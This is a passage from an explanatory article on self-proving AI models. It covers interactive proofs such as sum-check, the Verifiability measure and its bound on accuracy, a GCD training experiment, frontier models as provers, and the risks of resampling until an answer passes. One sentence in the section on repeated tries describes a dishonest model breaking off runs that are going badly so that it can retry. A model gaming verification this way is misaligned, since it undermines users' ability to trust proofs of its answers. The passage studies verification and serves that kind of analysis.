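4. She picks a random number for x₂, say 7. Paul's polynomial gives 12. No variables are left, so she puts 5 and 7 into the original formula and gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. This is not 12, and she rejects his claim.

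Veronica does all this arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only remainders, and picks her random numbers from 0 to p − 1. Paul escapes only if one of them lands where his wrong polynomial agrees with the right one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so this happens with probability at most 1/p in each round and at most 2/p overall. With 100 variables, the protocol takes 100 rounds, although the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. (The prime must then be larger than 2¹⁰⁰, so that two different counts never leave the same remainder.)

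More complicated formulas produce polynomials of higher degree, and two different ones can agree at more points. The sum-check tasks of Shu and colleagues have up to 400 rounds, and two different polynomials can agree at up to five points in each. The tasks use p = 2⁶¹ − 1, so the soundness error is at most 2,000/p, which is less than one in 10¹⁵.

Testing the formula on random settings would almost certainly miss a single exceptional one among 2¹⁰⁰, just as an accuracy test misses a rare bad question. In the sum-check protocol, even a count that is off by one forces Paul to send a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, so a random number is very likely to expose the error.

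### Which claims have a verifier

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed these algebraic methods around 1990, and Shamir soon used them to prove a more general theorem, IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier can establish every "yes". *PSPACE* is the class of those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a fixed limit on the number of moves. A computer can examine one line of play at a time and reuse its memory, but going through all of them may take longer than the age of the universe. According to the theorem, a powerful prover can still convince a fast verifier of the answer.

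Whether y is the correct output for x is itself a yes-or-no question, so the theorem also applies to the outputs of models. In his lecture, Paradise says it covers "any problem you could dream of solving".

The theorem also limits a verifier that talks to a single prover to questions in PSPACE. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) notes that, for any given verifier, a computer with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best possible strategy. It can go through the possible conversations one at a time and calculate how likely the verifier is to accept. This shows whether the claim is true, so every question in IP is also in PSPACE.

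A verifier can check more claims if it questions several provers separately. Ji and colleagues proved that a fast verifier can check the claim that a given computer program eventually stops if the provers share quantum entanglement, although no algorithm can decide this question for all programs. A self-proving model is a single prover, so its limit is PSPACE.

Researchers believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains questions much harder than any that can be settled with a certificate. Two other restrictions matter more to Bob in practice. First, somebody has to define the ground truth exactly, which is possible for an algebra problem but not for whether an essay is good. Second, the theorem does not limit how much work the honest prover must do, and this may be far too much for any real model.

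Amit and colleagues point to *doubly efficient* interactive proofs, in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum constructed such proofs in 2008 for a large class of problems, roughly those that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The verifier's running time is nearly proportional to the input's length. For these problems, producing a proof takes a realistic amount of computation, although a model still has to learn how.

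### Approximate answers, several answers and none

Amit and colleagues also give a more general version of the definition for cases in which a nearly correct answer is good enough. It uses a *loss function* ℓ(x, y), which measures how bad the output y is for the input x on a scale from 0 to 1, and a threshold λ, which is less than 1. The two conditions become:

- There is an honest prover that gets every output with ℓ(x, y) = 0 accepted with probability 1.
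- For every prover and every output with ℓ(x, y) > λ, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

In the prime-counting example, the loss for answers up to a billion is the distance from the right count divided by 10⁹, and for larger answers it is 1. If an error of up to 100 is acceptable, λ is 100/10⁹. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so an honest prover can always get 78,498 accepted. An answer of 79,000 is off by 502, and the verifier accepts it with probability at most s. An answer of 78,550 is off by only 52, so the definition does not limit how often the verifier accepts it. When the verifier accepts an answer, Bob can therefore conclude only that it is probably within 100 of the right count.

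The loss function determines which answers count as close. Amit and colleagues mention another one, the share of symbols in the output that would have to change to make it correct. By that measure, 9,000,000 is close to 1,000,000 because only one of the seven digits differs. This makes sense for a long text with a few wrong characters but not for a sum of money.

The general version also covers questions with several correct outputs or none, since the loss can be 0 for any number of outputs. Suppose the task is to find a divisor of a whole number, excluding 1 and the number itself. For 91, both 7 and 13 are correct, and an honest prover can get either one accepted. The user receives whichever one the model outputs.

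For 97, which is prime, there is no correct output. Completeness therefore does not apply, and by soundness the verifier accepts any given output with probability at most s. The model also cannot get the true answer "there is no such divisor" accepted, because the task asked for a divisor. To allow that answer, the designer would have to add "prime" to the possible outputs and write a check for proofs that a number is prime.

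## How often a model can prove its own answers

A sound and complete verifier might still reject every answer that Bob's model gives, because neither property concerns that model. The theory therefore needs a measure of how often the model proves its own answers.

### An honest prover exists, but the model may not be one

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which the honest prover has unlimited computing power and so could tell two graphs apart by trying every relabelling. Even in a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover is an algorithm somebody designed, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training.

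Being close to the honest prover may not help a model much either. For 212 and 159, Veronica accepts the multipliers 1 and −1 but rejects 1 and −2, even though only the second number is off, and only by one.

Even a small chance of error in each round makes a mistake likely over a long exchange. Suppose a model has given the right answer and has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each round of a sum-check, independent of the other rounds. It completes 100 rounds without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 400 rounds less than 2% of the time.

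Repeating an exchange to reduce the soundness error may also make the verifier reject more of the model's right answers. If a model gets a right answer accepted in 95% of single runs, it passes 20 independent runs in a row only 36% of the time.

### Verifiability

Amit and colleagues call their measure *Verifiability*. A model P_θ is *β-self-proving* with respect to a verifier V and an input distribution μ if

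Pr[⟨V, P_θ⟩(x, y) accepts] ≥ β,

where x is an input from μ and y is the model's own output on x. The probability on the left is the model's Verifiability, and from here on β stands for this probability itself.

To estimate β, we draw an input at random, let the model answer it, run the exchange with the verifier, and record whether the verifier accepts. The estimate is the share of acceptances over many inputs. Each result depends on the choice of input, the randomness in the model's text, and the verifier's random choices. Except in the rare cases where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, it accepts only if the model gives the right output and then proves it.

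The ground truth F* does not appear in the formula, so a test of Verifiability, unlike an accuracy test, needs no answer key. Developers can test the model on questions from real users if the verifier covers those questions.

The three properties differ in what they concern and how far they reach:

| Property | What it concerns | Where it holds | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The verifier | Every input, every wrong output, every prover | Mathematical proof |
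| Completeness | The verifier | Every input, but only for an honest prover | Mathematical proof |
| Verifiability | One model with one verifier | On average over inputs from μ | Test on sample inputs |

Amit and colleagues argue that we cannot expect a learned model to match the honest prover perfectly, or even to give the right output every time, so they do not require it to prove its answer to every input.

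Verifiability, like accuracy, is an average, so a model with a β of 96% may fail on the same 4% of questions every time, and Bob's question may be one of them. If it is, he would see a rejection, whereas an inaccurate model would just give him a wrong answer.

### High Verifiability implies high accuracy

If a model often gets its answers accepted by a sound verifier, most of its answers must be right. To see how many, let α be the exact probability that the model's output is correct. The verifier can accept in two ways:

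- The output is right and the verifier accepts it. This has probability at most α.
- The output is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. The output is wrong with probability 1 − α, and the verifier then accepts with probability at most s, so this has probability at most s(1 − α).

Adding the two gives

β ≤ α + s(1 − α),

and solving for α gives

α ≥ (β − s)/(1 − s).

Amit and colleagues use a simpler bound, α ≥ β − s. It is a little weaker because it allows for wrong acceptances on all inputs, although they can happen only when the output is wrong. Zhao and Kang (2026) prove the same bound in slightly different notation in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, their notes on Paradise's MIT lecture.

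The two bounds are nearly equal when s is tiny. If β is 96% and s is 1/2²⁴, both guarantee at least 96% accuracy, to within a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. But for a single round of the graph protocol, where s is 1/2, the simpler bound guarantees only 46% with the same β, while the sharper one guarantees 92%.

No formula that uses only β and s can improve on the sharper bound. Suppose a model answers "non-isomorphic" for every pair of graphs, and this is correct for 92% of pairs. It passes the single round on all of those. On the other 8% it can only guess the coin, so it passes half the time. Its Verifiability is then 92% + 4% = 96%, and its accuracy is 92%, which is exactly the sharper bound.

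The bound is useless if β is no larger than s. If all the pairs were isomorphic, the same model would always be wrong, but the verifier would still accept its answers half the time. A Verifiability figure therefore means little without the verifier's soundness error.

The same calculation works when the verifier accepts nearly correct answers. Then α is the share of outputs within the allowed error, such as prime counts off by at most 100.

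### Right answers without proofs

High accuracy does not imply high Verifiability. The small GCD model that never learned the multipliers has a Verifiability of zero.

Large models show a similar gap when they write software. *VeriContest* (2026) is a benchmark of programming-contest problems for which models write Rust programs, along with annotations that let Verus, a program verifier, confirm that a program meets a formal specification. The best of ten models scored 97.51% at writing code from a description in ordinary language. It scored 13.82% at proving, where it was given the code and the specification and had to supply only the annotations. The score fell to 6.76% when the model had to write the specification, the code and the proof.

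These low scores depend on the set-up as well as the model. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites similar results for GPT-5.5, which scored 92.18% for code and 13.95% for proofs with a single attempt at each problem. The title indicates that a different verifier made it possible to solve the benchmark.

More attempts also help. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes programs and proofs for another program verifier, Dafny, and repairs them using the verifier's feedback. It succeeded on 725 of the 782 problems (92.7%) in the benchmark DafnyBench. We can't compare this figure directly with the 13.82% because the problems are different, but it shows that a model can have a high proving rate on realistic programs if it can try again after a rejection.

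### A small model that learned to prove

Amit and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to supply the missing multipliers for GCDs. They used small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, with 6.3 million parameters each. They trained the models from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested them on 1,000 new pairs to measure how often each gave both the right divisor and multipliers that the verifier accepted.

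They compared plain training with three other methods:

- In *Transcript Learning*, the model imitates recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted.
- In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), the model tries out proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts.
- In *Annotated Transcript Learning*, the recorded exchanges also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm.

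| Training method | Correctness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so every answer it accepted was right. With Transcript Learning, the model therefore gave a right answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time, a right answer without a valid proof 38.5% of the time, and a wrong answer 1.2% of the time. Annotations reduced the share of right but unproved answers to 2.6%. All three methods lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with plain training.

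With 1,000 test pairs, the choice of pairs can easily shift a figure such as 60.3% by three percentage points. The differences in Verifiability are much larger than that, but the choice of pairs could explain the small differences in correctness between the three self-proving models.

The multipliers are harder to learn than the divisor. More than half of all pairs have a GCD of 1, and the researchers wrote the numbers in base 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), so the last digit shows whether any of these four primes divides a number. The multipliers follow no such simple pattern. If we pair 212 with 159, suitable multipliers are 1 and −1; with 160, they are −3 and 4; and with 161, they are 60 and −79.

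The annotated models proved their answers more often than they could have by only carrying out the steps shown in the annotations. The annotations included steps of Euclid's algorithm only up to a fixed cutoff, so a model that merely copied the procedure could prove its answers only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes by then. For every cutoff tested, the model's Verifiability was higher than the share of such pairs.

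RLVF needs no recorded proofs, but the model learns only from its successes, so it must already succeed sometimes. In the experiment, training started from a model that could prove fewer than half of its answers. It took a month and four days on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with annotations. These times may be a poor guide for large models, which start with far more knowledge.

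### Frontier models as provers

The GCD experiment used one simple certificate and a tiny model. Shu and colleagues used their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, to test ten general-purpose models as provers in 100 tasks with many different verifiers. The models were GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Terra, GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude 5 Opus, Claude 5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM 5.3, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3. Newer models exist, so the scores are not the best that AI can do today.

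The tasks fall into three tiers:

- **Certificates (36 tasks).** The model sends one message and the verifier checks it. For example, the model has to find the largest amount that can flow through a network of pipes. It submits a flow and also a cut, meaning a set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the destination. The flow proves that the amount is possible. If the pipes in the cut have exactly the same total capacity, no larger amount is possible.
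- **Multi-round proofs (40 tasks).** The model answers random challenges, as in the graph protocol and the sum-check protocol.
- **Existing tools (24 tasks).** The model writes proofs for Lean, for Dafny, or in DRAT, a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

In every multi-round task, the soundness error is below 1/2²³, or about one in eight million, so a pass almost certainly means the proof is genuine. Five of the six types of multi-round problem also have perfect completeness, and in the sixth an honest prover almost never fails by bad luck. A rejection is therefore almost certainly due to an error by the model rather than the verifier's random choices.

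In one of the graph tasks, a model must work out which of two graphs each of 24 shuffled graphs came from. The first graph consists of two rings with the same odd number of points, with each point joined to its partner in the other ring. The second is a single ring with twice as many points as either of those rings, each joined to the point opposite. Both graphs have at least 1,402 points, and three lines meet at every point. In the second graph, we can colour the points red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. This is impossible in the first, because colours cannot alternate around a ring with an odd number of points. A model that notices this difference can quickly identify the source of every shuffled graph.

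Each model could write and run code. It had ten minutes for a task and could not start again after a rejection. In one run of the whole benchmark, the models passed the following numbers of tasks:

| Model | Certificates (36) | Multi-round (40) | Existing tools (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
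| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The researchers also ran the benchmark three times each with two of the models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. On average, Sol passed 62.0 tasks overall, including 21.0 of the 40 multi-round tasks, and Terra passed 41.3 overall, including 9.3 multi-round tasks.

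The models' ranking depends on the verifier. Claude 5 Sonnet did best with the existing tools but passed only about half as many multi-round tasks as GPT-5.6-Sol. A general-purpose model therefore has a separate Verifiability for each verifier and input distribution.

These scores don't estimate how often the models could prove their answers to ordinary questions. Shu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one weaker model failed it, which lowers the scores, and only if GPT-5.6-Sol could complete the proof in ten minutes when given an explanation of the problem's hidden structure and a reference solution. So a fast enough prover existed for every task, but most of the models still failed most of the tasks.

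#### Why the proofs failed

Shu and colleagues examined the multi-round tasks that two of the models failed. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 16, and in eight of those it found a suitable method but did not complete the proof. GPT-5.6-Terra failed 31 and found a suitable method in seven of those.

Practical errors, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange, occurred in seven of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures (43.8%) and 18 of GPT-5.6-Terra's (58.1%). A run can involve both a practical error and an unsuitable method, so we can't tell from these figures how many proofs would have succeeded without the practical errors.

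Some kinds of advice in the prompt helped GPT-5.6-Terra pass many more of the 40 tasks. Without advice, it passed nine. Practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised this to 14. A hint about the general method left it at nine. With the hint, the model found a suitable approach more often, but then failed to turn it into a complete proof. When the prompt explained how the specific problem was constructed and suggested a strategy, the model passed 22. Bob could copy the practical tips from someone else, but he couldn't write the expert's problem-specific advice himself.

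Verifiability also depends on tools. On 18 of the certificate tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol passed 12 and GPT-5.6-Terra passed 10 when they could run code, but each passed only two when they could not. Verifiability is therefore a property of the whole system, including its tools, prompt and time limit. A company that changes any of these has to measure verifiability again, but doesn't need to re-examine the verifier's soundness.

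### When the questions change

Verifiability also depends on μ, so it can collapse when users start asking different questions. Suppose a GCD model proves its answer for 98% of pairs on which Euclid's algorithm is short, but for only 18% of pairs on which it is long. If long pairs make up 2.5% of inputs, its Verifiability is

0.975 × 98% + 0.025 × 18% = 96%.

If users then switch to inputs of which 90% are long pairs, it becomes

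0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 18% = 26%.

The verifier still rejects every wrong answer, so users get far fewer proofs but don't see false answers accepted. But since α is at least β here, the guaranteed minimum for average accuracy falls from 96% on the old inputs to 26% on the new ones.

A company that tracks the share of answers the verifier accepts each day would quickly notice a fall like this one, from 96% to 26%. Without a verifier, a similar fall in accuracy could go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody knows the right answers to users' questions.

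Models that write Lean proofs are sensitive to changes that seem superficial to a mathematician. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts rewrite 30 advanced problems to look different but require the same reasoning. One problem was to prove that the weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle. The rewritten version was to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set (one without dents or holes) containing the points. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the rewritten versions, but the sample was small and performance varied a great deal between branches of mathematics.

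*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports a milder effect on miniF2F, a widely used set of competition mathematics problems. The share of problems that no tested model could prove rose from 9.02% for the original statements to 13.93% for altered versions. Altering a statement can also make it harder, so unfamiliar wording may not explain the whole rise.

The way developers produce training examples can itself cause a mismatch. Amit and colleagues suggest working backwards when proofs are hard to find. Suppose a model must list the prime factors of p − 1 for a large prime p, as certain cryptographic systems require. Factoring a large number is hard, but a developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43, which is prime, so 43 and the factors 2, 3 and 7 become a training example.

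Constructing primes this way produces any number of correct examples with little computation, but these primes may differ from those that users ask about. Amit and colleagues warn that the model may learn patterns specific to the construction instead of a general skill. If developers also test the model on primes constructed this way, they will measure a high β that doesn't carry over to real use. They should therefore also test it on inputs from other sources.

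### Why train a model if an honest prover already exists

Transcript Learning requires recorded proofs, which usually come from an honest prover. Zhao and Kang report from the March 2026 lecture that training a model can still be worthwhile, because the model can take less computation to run than that prover. The honest prover has to handle every input, including the hardest, while the model only has to handle inputs from μ, which are often easier. Developers record the proofs and train the model once, and can then discard the honest prover.

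Suppose the honest prover takes an hour per question and the model takes ten seconds. If training requires 100,000 recorded proofs, the model must answer slightly more than 100,000 questions to save as much time as the prover spent producing those proofs.

They could also keep the honest prover in reserve and run it whenever the verifier rejects the model's attempt. With a β of 96%, they would need it for 4% of questions, and the average time per question would be

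10 + 0.04 × 3,600 = 154 seconds.

If β fell to 26% after the questions changed, the average wait would rise to about 45 minutes, but users would still get a proved answer to every question.

This argument doesn't apply to GCDs, because Euclid's algorithm is already very fast.

For many harder problems, the only known honest prover is far too slow to use. A program could find a Lean proof of any provable statement by checking every possible proof in order of length, but it would finish in a reasonable time only if the proof were very short. Developers then have to collect proofs from people or let the model learn from its own successes through RLVF. Zhao and Kang note that people rarely use an honest prover to generate training examples because running one takes so much computation. For such problems, a trained model may be the only prover that can produce a proof in a reasonable time.

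## What acceptance and rejection tell the user

Amit and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who wants to compute something in a high-risk setting. She has one input, x₀, and a model's output for it, y₀. She can't tell from an accuracy figure whether y₀ is right, so she runs the verifier herself on x₀ and y₀, and it sends queries to the model.

### What Alice learns from an acceptance

Soundness means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. Alice wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong. That probability can exceed s, because it also depends on how many right answers the verifier accepts.

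We can work out this second share for inputs drawn from μ. The model's output is wrong with probability 1 − α, and the verifier then accepts it with probability at most s. An answer is therefore both wrong and accepted with probability at most s(1 − α). The verifier accepts answers of any kind with probability β. Dividing one by the other gives

Pr[wrong, given that the verifier accepted] ≤ s(1 − α)/β.

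Suppose a good model with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8 gives 100,000 answers, which a verifier with s = 0.01 checks. Of these answers, 10,000 are wrong, and we expect the verifier to accept at most 100 of the wrong ones. It accepts 80,000 answers overall, so at most about 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong. This is lower than s because most of the model's answers are right.

Suppose the same verifier checks a very bad model, which is right only once in 1,000 questions (α = 0.001) but proves every right answer. The verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.01. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are right, and the verifier accepts them all. The other 99,900 are wrong, and it accepts about 999 of them. So about 999 of the 1,099 accepted answers are wrong, or about nine in ten. The verifier worked as intended and rejected 99% of the wrong answers, but there were so many that the 1% it accepted outnumber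 the right ones.

Success rates this low occur on hard problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If an agent with this success rate answered all 700 and a verifier with s = 0.01 checked the answers, up to seven wrong answers would pass on average, along with at most four right ones.

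Alice usually doesn't know α, but she can estimate β without an answer key by counting how often the verifier accepts. High Verifiability implies high accuracy, as the previous section showed, and using that bound in place of α gives

Pr[wrong, given that the verifier accepted] ≤ s(1 − β)/((1 − s)β).

This comes to about 0.25% for the good model, which is weaker than before but still reassuring, and about 90% for the bad model, which is the true figure. Alice could have spotted the problem from the acceptance rate alone, because the verifier accepted only 1.1% of the bad model's answers, and a model that was always wrong could have reached 1%.

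A much smaller soundness error removes the difficulty. The limit for the multi-round protocols of Shu and colleagues is s = 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. At that limit, the verifier would still accept the 100 right answers among the bad model's 100,000, but the expected number of accepted wrong answers would fall from 999 to 0.012. Only about one in 8,400 accepted answers would be wrong. The GCD verifier has s = 0, so it would accept no wrong answers, however bad the model.

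These shares are averages over μ, but Alice has one particular question. If the model always gets that question wrong, any answer the verifier accepts is wrong even when s is tiny, though the verifier would hardly ever accept one. Before she asks, her chance of getting a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is at most s, for her particular question and for any model. Once the verifier accepts an answer, she has serious reason to doubt it only if the model's chance of giving and proving the right answer to her question was about as small as s. When s is one in eight million, a bug in the verifier's code is a more realistic worry.

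### Trying until something passes

The limit s applies to one run of the verifier. If the verifier rejects y₀, Alice may keep asking the model for another answer until one passes. Each wrong answer passes with probability at most s, so the probability that some wrong answer passes in k tries is at most ks.

For a few tries this hardly matters. But AI systems can make a great many, and with s = 2⁻²³ and a million tries, ks is about 12%. If every try is wrong and passes independently with probability s, the exact figure is

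1 − (1 − 2⁻²³)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 11%.

With s = 0, the probability stays at zero for any number of tries.

To use this bound, Alice has to know k. Suppose a company runs the model and the verifier a million times and sends her only the answer that passed. The relevant limit is then 12% instead of one in eight million. She can restore the original limit by running the verifier again herself on that answer. The new run uses new random questions, so a wrong answer passes with probability at most s. She should also count any run that the model breaks off as a rejection. Otherwise a dishonest model could abandon every run that was going badly and start again.

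Alternatively, Alice can reduce the soundness error by repeating the protocol within each attempt. If every answer has to pass two runs, a wrong one passes both with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁶. Over a million attempts, the chance that any wrong answer passes is at most about one in 70 million.

With m runs per attempt, the limit on the total risk over k attempts is ksᵐ, so a few extra runs make up for a large number of attempts. Even the single-round graph protocol, with s = 1/2, can be made safe enough this way. To keep the total risk below one in a million over a million attempts, Alice needs 40 runs per attempt, because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a million times a million. For a billion attempts, she needs 50. The extra runs also make a model with a right answer fail more often.

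Repetition works because the verifier's new coins are independent of its old ones. It helps much less with a learned verifier (a trained model that judges answers), which tends to repeat its mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging removes random variation between evaluations but not a bias that they share. *FUSE* (2026) similarly argues that endless repetition only turns a partly random verifier into a deterministic one with the same balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers).

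Asking different models doesn't necessarily help either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, where the models' mistakes overlapped less, using nine verdicts improved the results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

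### Resampling with ordinary tests

Programmers already keep trying until something passes, usually with a set of test cases instead of a sound verifier. Researchers call this *resampling*. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by resampling.

One experiment used HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks with a few tests for each. A program was accepted if it passed the original tests, and counted as correct if it passed the much more thorough tests in an extended version, HumanEval+. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, because they contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

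Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy by resampling, even with unlimited computing power, because more tries produce more passing programs without making each one more likely to be correct.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this limit. For one task, let a be the probability that a single try produces a right answer that the checker accepts, and b the probability that it produces any answer that the checker accepts. If the user takes the first accepted answer, then N tries deliver a right answer with probability

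(a/b)(1 − (1 − b)ᴺ).

As N grows, this approaches a/b, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a is 13% and b is 35%. One try delivers a right answer 13% of the time, and ten tries do so about 37% of the time. More tries don't raise that figure, and in the other 63% of cases the user ends up with a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. When s is far smaller than a, almost everything the verifier accepts is right, so a and b are nearly equal and the limit is close to 100%.

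#### Later successes are less reliable

In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, programs that took more tries to pass were more likely to be wrong. This happens even though the model does not remember its earlier tries, because it solves the easy tasks quickly and the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard.

They illustrate this with a simple calculation, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It solves an easy task 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time, 58% of tasks are easy, and the tests let a quarter of wrong programs through. With these figures, a program that passes on the first try is wrong 16% of the time. This rises to 42% when the first program fails and the second passes, and to 58% when the first two fail and the third passes.

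Whether another try is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does, even if computing is free. If using a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, two tries are best in this example. If it does twice as much harm, one try is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model at all. In their experiments with four models, Stroebl and colleagues found the best number of tries was five or fewer when a mistake did four times as much harm as a right program did good. In their theoretical model, when a mistake did ten times as much harm, the best number was zero for almost every model they considered.

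These language models are now old, but later work found the same pattern. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied automatically checked solutions to mathematics problems, which developers use as training examples. They derived the same formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, assuming a checker that accepts every right answer. They then had human experts re-examine a sample of accepted solutions:

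| Attempts before a solution passed | Share of accepted solutions that experts judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Two language models judged the same kind of sample much more leniently. They marked 24.4% and 12.6% of the solutions that took five to eight attempts as wrong.

#### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval analysis with 17 models and found that wrong programs by stronger models passed the original tests more often than those by weaker models. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This at first seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues.

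Both findings are correct because they concern different probabilities, which Alice has to keep apart. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

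The rise from 1.5% to 31% also shows that a fixed set of tests has no known limit on how often wrong programs pass, so a rate measured for one model is a poor guide to the rate for the next. A sound verifier's s is a limit set in advance for all models, including ones that make very convincing mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues therefore exempt proof checkers from their conclusions. A user with a proof checker can keep trying and lose only time.

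### What Alice learns from a rejection

A rejection means that the verifier was not convinced in this run. The answer may be wrong, or it may be right and the model failed to prove it. The GCD experiment shows how common the second case can be. Since its verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the share of rejected answers that were right is exactly

(α − β)/(1 − β).

For every 1,000 pairs of numbers, the three training methods led to these results:

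| Training method | Accepted | Rejected but right | Rejected and wrong | Share of rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript Learning | 603 | 385 | 12 | 97% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 783 | 206 | 11 | 95% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 960 | 26 | 14 | 65% |

If Alice used the first of these models and assumed every rejected answer was wrong, she would be mistaken 97% of the time. The 65% figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only about 40 rejections, but most of those rejected answers were also right.

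The user learns something from a rejection, and she learns more if the model is a good prover. With Transcript Learning, 1.2% of all answers were wrong, compared with 3% of the rejected ones, so a rejection should hardly change her opinion of y₀. With annotations, the figures were 1.4% and 35%, because few right answers are rejected when the model can prove nearly all of them. If a model proved every right answer, every rejected answer would be wrong, but neither soundness nor completeness guarantees that a trained model will do this.

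The benchmark of Shu and colleagues is a more extreme example. Every task had a valid proof, so it would be wrong to conclude from any of the best model's 38 failures that no proof existed.

### Why "yes" and "no" may need different proofs

Suppose Alice asks whether a delivery van can visit 60 towns and return home within 1,000 kilometres. If the answer is yes, the model can send a route, and she can check it by adding up the distances. If the model sends no suitable route, she learns very little, because there may be no such route or the model may not have found it. Even if the model answers no, a verifier that only checks routes can't confirm this. Nobody knows a general way to write a short, quickly checkable certificate that no route is short enough.

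Similarly, a model's failure to find a relabelling doesn't prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. Alice needs the protocol with secret coins to get such a proof.

Completeness covers every input, so if the possible outputs are "yes" and "no", the verifier must be able to check proofs of both. A program that can only check proofs of "yes" would reject every "no", including the correct ones, so it wouldn't count as a verifier for this ground truth.

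In principle, any yes-or-no question with an interactive proof for "yes" also has one for "no". Because IP = PSPACE, a computer can answer such a question using a polynomial amount of memory. It can answer the opposite question by reversing its output, so that question is also in PSPACE and has an interactive proof. But the proof of "no" may need many rounds and a far more powerful prover, even if "yes" has a simple certificate.

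When both kinds of proof are available, Alice can ask for either. She then gets a proof of "yes", a proof of "no", or no proof, which leaves the question open.

### When another attempt helps

When the verifier rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues advise Alice to generate a new one or find a better model. Most rejected answers in the GCD experiment were right, so she can also keep y₀ and ask only for a new proof. This takes one more try, and if y₀ is wrong, the verifier still accepts it with probability at most s.

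She should not simply replace y₀ with a new answer that also lacks a proof. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses this strategy for systems that flag suspicious answers. Suppose a system flags N answers, of which a share π really are wrong. A second attempt corrects a share R of the wrong ones but spoils a share D of the right ones. The number of right answers then changes by

N(πR − (1 − π)D).

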